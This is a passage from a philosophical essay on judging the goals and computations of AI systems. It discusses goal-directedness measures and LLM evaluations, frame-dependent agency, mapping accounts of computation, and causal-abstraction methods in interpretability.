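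The experiments used a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the system towards it. The target was enlarged from one square to four, and a policy that was optimal for each size was tested. Measured against the reward it was optimal for, the policy's score fell from 37.8 with one target square to 18.9 with four. An easy target gives less evidence of a goal because many policies do well on it by accident. When a neural network instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score with four squares was about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the one it was optimal for. An observer who inferred the goal from the best-predicting utility function would have got it slightly wrong, at least by the standards of the people who set the task.

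MEG is also poor at separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects an outcome only through one intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. For example, if every route to the mark must end in a particular doorway, the route machine scores at least as high for reaching the doorway as for reaching the mark. Kenton and colleagues' experiments could separate the two because they break the connection between the step and the outcome. MEG also covers only the situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might fix this. For the route machine, that would mean scoring it again after moving the mark out of its usual corner.

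### Allowing for ability

A clumsy mouse that badly wants the cheese gets a low MEG score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from skill by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities. They define goal-directedness as

*GD* = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*C* − *R*₀),

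where *R* is the system's average performance, *R*₀ is the performance of random choice, and *C* is the best that anyone with the system's abilities could do. A score of 1 means that the system uses its abilities fully, even if they are poor.

The hard part is estimating *C*. In one task, a language model had to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest possible tower. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10 per cent each time. Everitt and colleagues first had the model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. With five blocks, a random tower averages 15 cm and a perfect one 17.5 cm. If the simulated builder averaged 17.2 cm but the model averaged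 only 16.7 cm, the model's score would be (16.7 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or about 0.77.

In other tasks, the models had to plan two towers of nearly equal height, and then build them while some of their actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them. A final task combined all the earlier ones. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information, and often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on two tasks, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging it to try harder helped only a little.

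Everitt and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to use an ability that the model has. But a model might measure well and plan well, yet lose track when it has to do both, which looks more like a missing ability than a lack of effort. They also excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, though such runs were rare for the larger models. Their measure starts from a goal that somebody has given the system. It could show that the route machine fails on very large grids because it runs out of memory, when it might have seemed to be no longer aiming for the mark. But it would not help someone who had not already thought of the mark as a possible goal.

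### Missing cheese, vague goals and other mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid where there is none. Nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, so its MEG score is 0 whether it searches every corner or wanders about. The case is similar to Okasha's salmon, which heads for a stream that has dried up.

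MacDermott and colleagues could reply that their measure averages over many situations. If half the grids contain cheese and the mouse can't tell which ones, searching is a better policy than wandering, so a mouse that searches will score higher. This reply works for most animals and machines, because they have usually had some success in the past, but not for a mouse that only ever meets empty grids. Measuring relative to capability doesn't solve every such case either, although Rajcic and Søgaard think it could help in theory. They imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. Random behaviour is the best the stone can do, so the top and bottom of Everitt and colleagues' fraction are both 0 and the stone has no score.

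The complaint about granularity applies more widely. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, an ingredient of the cheese or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt there is a general way to distinguish the longer description from the shorter one.

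Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key first. Then they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of its attempts, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Its goal may have been just to reach the square, with the key as a distraction, or it may have been to reach the square and collect any keys that were handy. Both descriptions predict the same moves in grids without keys, so an interpretationist would choose between them by how well they predict the moves in grids with keys. This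 is sensible, but it can settle only the differences that someone has thought to test.

Prediction becomes harder still with several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Its answer depends on what it thinks the first mouse believes about it. A model of one agent in a world without other agents leaves this out. Kenton and colleagues' definition allows for several agents, provided that each plays its best response to the others, but computing those responses can take time that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits measurement in practice, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is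 not evidence that it is absent.

They doubt that looking inside would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for anyone to identify it by looking inside. But the experiment shows only that this classifier failed to find the difference in the raw weights. The networks did differ in a way that mattered, since anyone could presumably have told the two groups apart by running them on examples from each task.

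### Does a frame make the verdict arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the worry. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that attributing it to a system requires four choices, which together form a "reference frame". The first is where to draw the system's boundary. For the route machine, the boundary might contain only the table, or also the procedure that rewrites it. The second is which causal variables decide whether the system is the source of its own actions, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The third is when the pursuit of a goal is meaningful, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. The fourth is which changes count as adapting. The route machine's frozen table gives different moves on different squares,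 but the table itself never changes.

Consistent interpretations are easy to find. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) shows that one can consistently interpret even a machine with no outputs as modelling its own influence on its surroundings. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything relevant.) The machine's "actions" then exist only in the interpretation. MEG excludes this case because a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, but whoever applies MEG still has to choose which outcomes to score.

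Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. They propose a test of the system's own workings. Class I systems react to their input without memory. Class II systems have a memory but combine it with new input by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule changes through the system's activity, and Kagan and colleagues hold that only these can be agents. They place the thermostat in Class I and think most people would agree that it is not a true agent.

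Their objection identifies a drawback of frame-dependence but doesn't show that frame-dependence is false. Their own classes also seem to depend on a frame. They put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are also either on or off, in Class II. Turing remarked in 1948 that a machine cannot strictly modify itself, which raises a difficulty for the boundary between Classes II and III. The route machine belongs to Class III if its rule is its table, since the table changes, but to Class II if its rule is the fixed procedure that rewrites the table and the table is only part of its memory.

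Still, a verdict about a system's goals can depend on the choice of variables without being arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train has a speed of 0 relative to the train and perhaps 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are matters of fact. Similarly, once we choose the variables, the mouse's 0.28 bits follow from its behaviour, and people who use different variables don't contradict each other. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such a rule for goals.

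Some frames are also better than others for a given job. To predict where the counter will go while the table is frozen, an engineer can draw the boundary round the table. To predict what the machine will do next month, the engineer must include the procedure that rewrites the table. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them, but suggest that Dennett's view might supply a principle, which is to choose the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. By that standard the broken thermostat has no goal worth mentioning, since "it always sets 20 degrees" predicts everything that attributing a goal to it would predict.

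If two frames attribute different goals to a system but predict it equally well under every intervention anyone could make, the principle doesn't determine which is right. An interpretationist should then say that there is no further fact about which goal the system has. Anyone who rejects this must hold that something besides prediction determines the goal, such as the system's internal structure or its history.

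### From goals to desires

A further question is whether a goal of this kind amounts to a desire. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), among others, have asked in what sense agents built on language models have goals. MacDermott and colleagues take from Dennett the principle that people may attribute mental states to a system whenever doing so helps predict it. On this principle, a thoroughgoing interpretationist will see little difference between such a goal and a desire. On the rival view, which Rajcic and Søgaard associate with "belief, desire, intention" theories of action, a reason for acting is an inner state that causes the action, so a high MEG score would be at most evidence of a desire.

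Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy important conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, and support this with research on the models' internals. Behavioural tests mainly provide evidence about dispositions, and a single score provides little even about those. A person's desires normally depend on many beliefs. Someone who wants a key to open a door loses interest on learning that there is no door, but GPT-OSS-20B sometimes went for the key anyway. Before calling this tendency a desire, one would want to know what else affects it, and one good prediction about keys doesn't show that.

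A high score does not show that a system has moral standing, meaning that its interests count for its own sake. If the proposed goal is to keep a room near a set temperature, a thermostat that switches the heater on exactly when the room is too cold scores a full bit for each decision, as much as a mouse that always finds the cheese. If that were enough for moral standing, opening a window on a cold day would wrong the thermostat, at least slightly. The score gives no reason to believe this, because the calculation uses only what the system does, and not whether it feels anything or is worse off when it fails. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes a thermostat considered on its own, but it also leaves out feelings and welfare. Kagan and colleagues would describe any two systems with the same informational properties in the same terms, but they add that this does not make the two morally equivalent.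 Having goals may still be one of several requirements for moral standing, in which case a thermostat would meet one of them.

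## Computation judged by internal causal structure

Many philosophers hold that a system performs a computation only if its internal causes are organised in the right way, whatever its outward behaviour. They call the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out *implementation*. A good account of implementation would help an engineer find out whether the rewritten route machine still works out distances or has switched to another procedure, but it is hard to specify which causal organisation a computation requires.

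### The rock that computes 0101

On the most permissive view, a physical system performs a computation if there is any step-for-step mapping from its physical states to the computation's states. This view goes back to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the *simple mapping account*.

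The simple mapping account counts far too many systems as computing. The encyclopedia gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature *T* to *T*+1, *T*+2 and *T*+3. If we map *T* and *T*+2 onto 0, and *T*+1 and *T*+3 onto 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, produces the same sequence when its output feeds back into its input. On this account, the rock therefore implements the gate.

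The same trick works for much longer computations. Someone could write down the first thousand configurations of the route machine on a particular grid and use them to label the rock's next thousand temperatures. The rock would then count as having found its way to the mark. Ian Hinckfuss made a similar suggestion, which William Lycan discussed in print in 1981. So much goes on among the molecules in a pail of water that the pail might, by chance, briefly run a human being's program.

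In 1988 Putnam turned examples of this kind into a rigorous argument that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Putnam divided the system's history into as many stretches as there are steps in the automaton's sequence of states, then mapped each stretch onto the corresponding state. Stretches mapped onto the same state need have nothing physical in common. In 1992 John Searle reached a similar conclusion by arguing that whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it, so any sufficiently complex object can be described as carrying out any computation.

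Putnam's conclusion is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs. If only certain physical events count as pressing a key or displaying a digit, a rock can't implement a calculator, because nobody can get sums out of it. But a system with the right inputs and outputs still implements every automaton that would connect them in the same way, and there are infinitely many of those. This weaker conclusion matters more for an opaque machine, because the engineer can already see where the counter starts and stops and wants to know which procedure takes it from one to the other. On the simple mapping account, the machine implements every procedure that would do so.

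If computation were defined only by inputs and outputs, explaining thought as computation would be pointless, since the explanation would apply equally to anything with the same inputs and outputs. Computer scientists also couldn't claim that one of two machines uses the more efficient algorithm.

### Conditions on the mapping

Most philosophers who reject this conclusion still accept that computation involves a mapping, but they restrict which mappings count. Copeland, the editor of Turing's papers, objected in 1996 that Putnam started with the computation and divided up the system's history to fit it. A genuine description starts with the system's physical states, fixes what each one stands for, and then uses the computation to work out what comes next. In Putnam's rock example, the person assigning the labels does all the computing, and the labels don't help predict the rock's next temperature.

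Copeland and the philosopher David Chalmers both added that a mapping must also hold for what *would* have happened in other circumstances. A NOT gate would go to 1 whenever it was in state 0. A rock at temperature *T* would warm up in the morning but might cool down in the evening. Chalmers and others also required that each physical state *cause* the next. The rock fails this test too, because the sun, not its having been at *T*, causes it to reach *T*+1. A computer also needs outside energy, but its present state determines its next state.

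Chalmers went further by describing an abstract machine's state as a list of values, one for each component. On his account, a physical system implements the machine only if it has a distinct part for each component and the parts affect one another as the machine's rules specify. The rock's temperature is a single number, so it has no parts to match the components. The requirement also makes it much harder to pass off an arbitrary labelling as an implementation. A machine with ten two-valued components has 1,024 possible combinations of values, and each must lead to the right next combination, even if it never occurs. Labelling a system's history after the event covers only the combinations that did occur.

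Godfrey-Smith proposed that the physical states that map onto one computational state should also be physically similar. This rules out Putnam's arbitrary groupings, but it doesn't specify how similar the states must be.

Even with these conditions, everything computes something, because everything has some causal structure. Chalmers accepts this. He holds that a rock computes in the same sense as a laptop but performs different computations. Gualtiero Piccinini objects that any moderately complex system fits indefinitely many computational descriptions. A model of a galaxy can use larger or smaller cells and longer or shorter time steps, and it seems odd to say that the galaxy is running all of these models at once.

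Anderson and Piccinini (2024) therefore propose a stricter *robust mapping account*. The system's parts must have physical states for every value of every variable in the computation, and the system's physical changes must map onto the computational ones. Each physical state must also carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The rock fails this last condition because its physical states carry too much information. Someone who learns that the rock is at *T*+2 knows that this is the second 0 in the sequence, which they couldn't tell from learning only that a NOT gate is at 0.

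Anderson and Piccinini argue that any mapping that meets their conditions also meets the earlier ones, because it will respect causes and group similar states together. Piccinini co-wrote the encyclopedia entry that reports this argument, so the entry's favourable verdict is not independent. The condition about information neatly explains why the rock does not compute, but it may also exclude some systems that plainly do.

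### Swapping values inside a circuit and a network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains how to check whether causes match, using a mathematical theory of *causal abstraction*. In this theory, a simple model describes a detailed system correctly if interventions on the two have matching effects.

They start by writing both the system and the computation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value from the values of other variables. To intervene on a variable is to override its rule, for example by holding it at 1 whatever its usual causes are doing. If *L* is the detailed model and *H* is the simple one, the main requirement is that

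τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*)).

Here *i* is an intervention on the detailed model, and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the simple one. "Run" computes the values of all the variables, and τ translates the detailed values into the simple ones. Intervening on the detailed system and then translating the outcome should therefore give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the simple model with it. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a translation.

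The main example comes from psychology. A child sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects within each pair match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can learn to do this, but pigeons have not managed it. One natural procedure is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and compare the two results.

A small circuit can carry out this procedure. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate, *B*₁, outputs 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Another gate, *B*₂, does the same for the last two. The output *C* is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise.

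Geiger and colleagues compare this circuit with a small neural network that contains no such gates. Its units only add up weighted numbers and replace any negative total with 0. In the first row, two units calculate *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁, and two more calculate *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃. If the first pair of inputs match, the first two units are both 0. If not, one of them is 1 and the other is 0. The sum of the two units, *p*, is therefore the difference between the first two inputs, ignoring its sign. The sum of the other two units, *q*, is the difference between the last two inputs. A second row of units then calculates *p* − *q*, *q* − *p*, *p* and *q*, and the output unit combines them with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. The output comes to

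*Y* = |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*), or 0 if that is negative.

If both pairs match, *Y* is 0. If neither pair matches, the total is −1.98, so *Y* is again 0. If only one pair matches, *Y* is 0.01. We can therefore read *Y* = 0 as "alike" and anything above 0 as "not alike". The last two weights have to be negative, because with +0.99 the network would give the wrong answer when neither pair matches.

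This shows only that the circuit and the network give the same answers. To compare what causes those answers, an experimenter can use an *interchange intervention*, which sets an internal variable to the value it would have had on a different input. Suppose the input is (0, 0, 1, 0), where the first pair match and the second pair differ. The experimenter takes the internal value for the second pair from another input, (0, 1, 1, 1), and leaves everything else unchanged.

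| Run | *B*₁, *B*₂ in the circuit | Circuit's output | First row of the network | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, meaning 0 |
| Input (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01, meaning 0 |
| First input with the second pair's value from the other | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, meaning 1 |

Both inputs normally give the answer 0, but after the swap the circuit and the network both give 1. The swap can't have just copied the other input's answer, since that was also 0. The 1 comes from combining one fact about the first input with one fact about the second, as the circuit's procedure requires. The network also matches the circuit on every other swap of this kind, so its third and fourth units together play the causal role of *B*₂.

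It is less clear whether the network also meets Anderson and Piccinini's condition. When the inputs in the second pair differ, the network's units indicate which one was 1, while *B*₂ = 0 indicates only that they differ. If the condition covers the earlier steps of a computation and not just the later ones, the network fails it because its units carry more information than *B*₂ does.

### When the values are spread over many units

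A trained network is unlikely to be this tidy. Geiger and others (2024) trained a network on the same task and looked for groups of units that played the roles of *B*₁ and *B*₂, but didn't find any. They found counterparts to *B*₁ and *B*₂ only after translating the network's internal activity into new variables.

A made-up case with two units shows how this can work. The first unit's activity is *b*₁ − *b*₂ and the second's is *b*₁ + *b*₂, where *b*₁ is 1 if the first pair of inputs match and 0 if they don't, and *b*₂ is the same for the second pair. Changing either unit alone changes both *b*₁ and *b*₂. But half the sum of the activities is *b*₁, and half the second activity minus half the first is *b*₂. The units are at 1 and 1 on the input (0, 0, 1, 0), and at −1 and 1 on (0, 1, 1, 1). To give the first input the *b*₂ of the second, the experimenter converts the activities to *b*₁ and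 *b*₂, replaces *b*₂, and converts back, which puts the units at 0 and 2. Apart from a change of scale, the conversion rotates the axes by 45 degrees.

An *alignment map* is a function that translates a network's internal states into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Researchers usually find it by training. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map so that the network's and the algorithm's outputs agree after as many swaps as possible. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of new swaps after which they agree.

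Most of this work allows only linear maps, such as rotations, partly because later layers of a network can easily read information stored linearly. But a network might store some information non-linearly. Csordás and others trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the direction of the activity stored the symbol while its size stored the position, so no linear map could separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that is stored non-linearly and plays a causal role in a large pretrained language model. Still, the definition of causal abstraction allows non-linear maps too.

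Another circuit for the same task, also from Geiger and colleagues, suggests the answer. Its internal variable *D*₁ records whether the first pair match. *D*₂ holds the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *D*₂. No part of this circuit records whether the second pair match, and *D*₁ has no effect on the output. Yet one can define a variable that is 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal and 0 when they differ. On every input, this variable shows whether the second pair match.

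With this translation, the circuit implements the original procedure if the experimenter may make fairly elaborate interventions. For example, to set the supposed *B*₁ to 0, the experimenter must hold *D*₁ at 0 and rewire *D*₂ so that it indicates whether the second pair differ. Many people would say the experimenter has built the original procedure into the circuit instead of finding it there.

### Every algorithm on every network

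Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If alignment maps may be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list never ends, as one can list all sentences.
- Different inputs always put each layer of the network into different states, so that no information about the input is lost.
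- For each layer and each possible output, some state of the layer leads to that output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network already gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if one ignores rounding, the assumption that no information is lost almost certainly holds for randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two that produced the same internal state. The theorem covers interchange interventions, which take the new values from other inputs or earlier swaps, but not interventions that set the variables to arbitrary values.

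The proof puts the algorithm's answers into the map. Suppose the inputs are again (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), and the network gives the right answers without tracking the second pair separately. The map redescribes the state of a layer as a list of numbers, each of which by itself encodes the whole state, and therefore the whole input. When the experimenter swaps one of these numbers, labelled *B*₂, for the corresponding number from the other input, the list contains codes for two different inputs.

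No ordinary run produces such a list, so the map can translate it back into any state that ordinary runs don't use. After this swap the algorithm outputs 1, so the map is defined to use a state from which the rest of the network will also output 1. The proof covers every such swap, and its assumptions guarantee enough unused states. The resulting map never fails, whichever algorithm one started with.

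This is close to Putnam's conclusion about automata with inputs and outputs, but it is harder to avoid. Putnam's mappings were wrong about what would happen in other circumstances, whereas these maps correctly predict the effect of every swap the theorem covers, so they seem to satisfy the conditions philosophers introduced to rule his mappings out. Geiger and colleagues think the theorem plausibly affects all the earlier causal accounts.

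Chalmers could object that the numbers in the list are not separate physical parts, since each depends on every unit in the layer. But that objection would also rule out *b*₁ and *b*₂, which were not separate physical parts either and which we would want to keep. Anderson and Piccinini seem to have a stronger objection, because a number that encodes the whole input contains far more information than a 0 or 1 should. They would have to show that their condition doesn't also exclude ordinary networks, which retain a lot of unnecessary information.

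### Maps that do the network's work

An alignment map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They compared maps that only select individual units, linear maps, and a map that was itself another neural network, of a type whose calculations can be run backwards.

The first experiments used the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the first layers of a trained network matched the natural procedure well, but the third layer matched it much less well. Earlier researchers had found the same difference and could take it as a sign of where in the network the comparison happened. With non-linear maps, every layer matched almost perfectly. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

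The maps failed for one proposed algorithm, which copied the first object and worked out the answer from the copy in a single step. It matched in only about 50 per cent of new swaps, no better than guessing, whichever kind of map was used. A map trained on only 1,000 examples matched in over 99 per cent of them, which suggests that a perfect map exists but is too complicated for this method to learn in general.

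Further experiments used Pythia language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the two names come in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time, then picks the name that completes the pattern. Only the two largest of the four model sizes learned the task.

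Sutter and colleagues nevertheless found non-linear maps with 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy for models of every size before any training, when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to networks that give the right answers.

Translating a model's internal state through the map and straight back changes nothing, so the map can't help the model with an ordinary sentence. After a swap, however, translating back can put the model into a different state, and training has adjusted the map so that this state leads to the right name. The model's score therefore reflects a task that the map has learned.

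Linear maps gave more believable results. The largest model began to get the names right after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of its linear map rose along with its performance. The most complex non-linear map was almost perfect throughout, so its accuracy did not show when the model had learned the task. But even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on ordinary sentences, so the map may have learned some of the task too.

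Researchers have met this problem before with *probes*, small models trained to read a piece of information from another model's internal activity. A powerful probe may compute the information itself instead of reading it. Interventions seemed better because they test whether the model *uses* the information, not just whether it can be extracted. But in the experiment on random models, a powerful map made the model appear to use information that it did not use.

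Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss procedures that a network follows, while those who allow any map will find whatever they look for. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map can be. Millhouse proposed in 2019 that the best map is the one with the shortest program for turning the physical description into the computational one. This would penalise maps that contain long lists of answers, but researchers would still have to decide how much longer a program can be in exchange for a more accurate match.

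### Several algorithms for one network

Even with restricted maps, there may be more than one answer. Sutter and colleagues report that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and others, 2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of a network.

It can be harmless for a network to match more than one algorithm, as when one algorithm is a less detailed version of another. In the task with two pairs, one algorithm keeps track of whether each pair matches, while another keeps track of only the first pair and does the rest in a single step. A network that matches the first algorithm also matches the second, because the second only leaves out a detail. Geiger and colleagues give a similar example from machine learning, where a program can correctly be called both "gradient descent" and a particular version of it with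 fixed settings.

The problem is more serious when the algorithms disagree about what an intervention would do. Changing the record for the first pair changes the answer in the original circuit, but changing *D*₁ in the circuit with *D*₁ and *D*₂ does not. An engineer who wants to repair a fault needs to know which is true of the actual machine, and can't find out from ordinary inputs because the two descriptions agree on all of them. The engineer can find out by intervening on the record, but only after deciding which physical changes count as intervening on it, and that is determined by the choice of map.

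A similar difficulty arises when several parts of a network seem to store whether the second pair match, because the network might normally use only one of them. Makelov and others (2024) argued that intervening on one part of a model can change its behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, which can mislead the experimenter into thinking the model was already using that part. Wu and others replied that this may depend on how one evaluates the method and what one means by a cause.

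### The reply from prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem rather than change their definition to avoid it. They think a causal explanation should show what would happen if things were different and how one could control the system. Even the strangest map does this for the changes it covers, because an experimenter who had it could make the network behave exactly as the algorithm would after any swap. They conclude that every network that meets the assumptions and performs a task implements every algorithm for that task, but that most of these facts explain nothing.

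They argue that a good explanation should help people predict behavior they haven't yet seen. This matters because researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, often want to know how it will change with more training, and usually study tasks with vague boundaries. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should be able to compare shapes with arrows. A map fitted to the shapes and faces, with an answer stored for each swap, gives no basis for predicting what the child will do with arrows.

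There is some evidence that this works in practice. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and others (2025), who used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models, then used those variables to predict whether the models would answer new versions of a task correctly. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, and a new version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The models tended to succeed when they correctly matched the new input to a procedure they already had.

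The experiments with names also support the reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, its accuracy was low. This shows that the map was partly a record of particular names. If a map still worked on names, sentence patterns and topics it was not trained on, its success would be much harder to explain unless the model had something like the proposed procedure.

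But the reply depends on which new cases count. The maps that scored 100 per cent on untrained models had also passed a test on new examples, and failed only when the names changed too, so a researcher who tested only new sentences would have wrongly accepted them. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the required range of cases depends on how people want to use the explanation. People with different aims can therefore reach different answers to "what is this network computing?"

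The reply also brings the causal account closer to interpretationism, since a description counts as a good one because of what it predicts. However, MacDermott and colleagues' measure uses only predictions about actions, so it gives the same score to two machines with the same policy. Causal abstraction has more evidence to work with, because it also uses predictions about what happens when someone changes the machine's internal state, and these can differ between the two machines. But it no longer provides a fact about implementation that is both informative and independent of anyone's interests. Someone who wanted such a fact would have to defend a restriction on maps for its own sake, and Geiger and colleagues doubt that an account based only on intervention and control could justify one.

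Suppose a network carries out the two-pair procedure perfectly except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with this exception written into it fits the network exactly, so Geiger and colleagues strictly have to say that the network implements that algorithm, not that it makes an error in following the original procedure. They suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may still be the better explanation, either because simple descriptions usually predict more or because a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. The network's causal structure alone doesn't decide between the two algorithms, which is one reason why Piccinini's own account of computation also refers to the functions of a mechanism's parts.

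### Interventions on the route machine

The rewritten route machine still meets Chalmers's conditions because it runs on the same hardware, where memory has separate cells and each instruction causes the next step. The engineer has to find out *which* procedure it follows. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar problem in brain science, where researchers who could record and alter every neuron at will might still not understand how anyone thinks.

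The engineer can't tell from successful behaviour where to look. According to several theorems, a system that performs well enough at certain tasks must contain something that corresponds to a model of its surroundings. Geiger and colleagues point out that these theorems put no limit on how complicated the correspondence may be, so they are open to the same worry as the simple mapping account. The counter's regular arrival at the mark might guarantee that the table contains a "model" of the grid in this sense, but nobody would know how to find or use it.

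Suppose the engineer suspects that the machine's table still calculates how far each neighbouring square is from the mark and sends the counter to the nearest one. The engineer finds a group of memory cells whose contents seem to give the distance for the square on the right. On one grid, the square above the counter is 4 steps from the mark and the square on the right is 6 steps away, so the counter moves up. On a second grid, the square on the right is only 2 steps away. In the middle of a run on the first grid, the engineer overwrites those cells with the contents they had on the second. If the hypothesis is correct, the counter should now move right, although the first grid has not changed.

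One success wouldn't prove much, particularly if the engineer had tried thousands of groups of cells first. The engineer should choose the cells and the translation using one set of grids, then test them on larger grids with different walls and the mark in new places. The translation should also be too simple to find the routes itself. The engineer could also apply the same method to a table of random instructions. If that table scores highly too, a high score for the real table is no evidence that the machine calculates distances.

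If the hypothesis passes, the engineer has learned something that watching the counter could not show, because a machine with a stored list of moves might follow the same routes on the same grids. That machine would have no cells whose contents could redirect the counter in this way. The engineer can also move the mark to find out which place the distances are measured to. If the numbers change, they measure the distance to the mark. If they stay the same, they may measure the distance to the corner where the mark usually is.

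Even so, the same calculation could serve a different goal. A machine could work out every distance correctly and then send the counter to the neighbouring square *farthest* from the mark. The cells would hold the same numbers, and the engineer could still redirect the counter by changing them. This machine might be avoiding the mark on purpose, or it might be a route-finder with one faulty instruction. By intervening, the engineer could learn exactly how the instruction affected the counter, but not whether it was a fault.

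## Purpose judged by what the system was made, trained or selected to do

An instruction that sends the counter away from the mark is faulty only if it is there to do something else. The engineer who calls it faulty therefore needs the idea of a teleological function, which is what a thing is there to do. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives the example of a can opener that is for opening cans even though it won't open one, however hard anyone forces it. Philosophers disagree about where such functions come from, and their answers give different results for a machine that writes its own parts.

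### Computing wrongly

Piccinini makes function part of the definition of computation. On his *mechanistic account*, a computing system is a mechanism whose organised parts have functions, and one function of the whole is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, he defines a *vehicle* as a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change there and leave. In his earlier *Computing Mechanisms*, vehicles were strings of symbols, but the account now also covers machines that work on continuous quantities. The rule depends only on the differences between vehicles that matter to the computation, so a machine made of gears and one made of transistors can follow the same rule.

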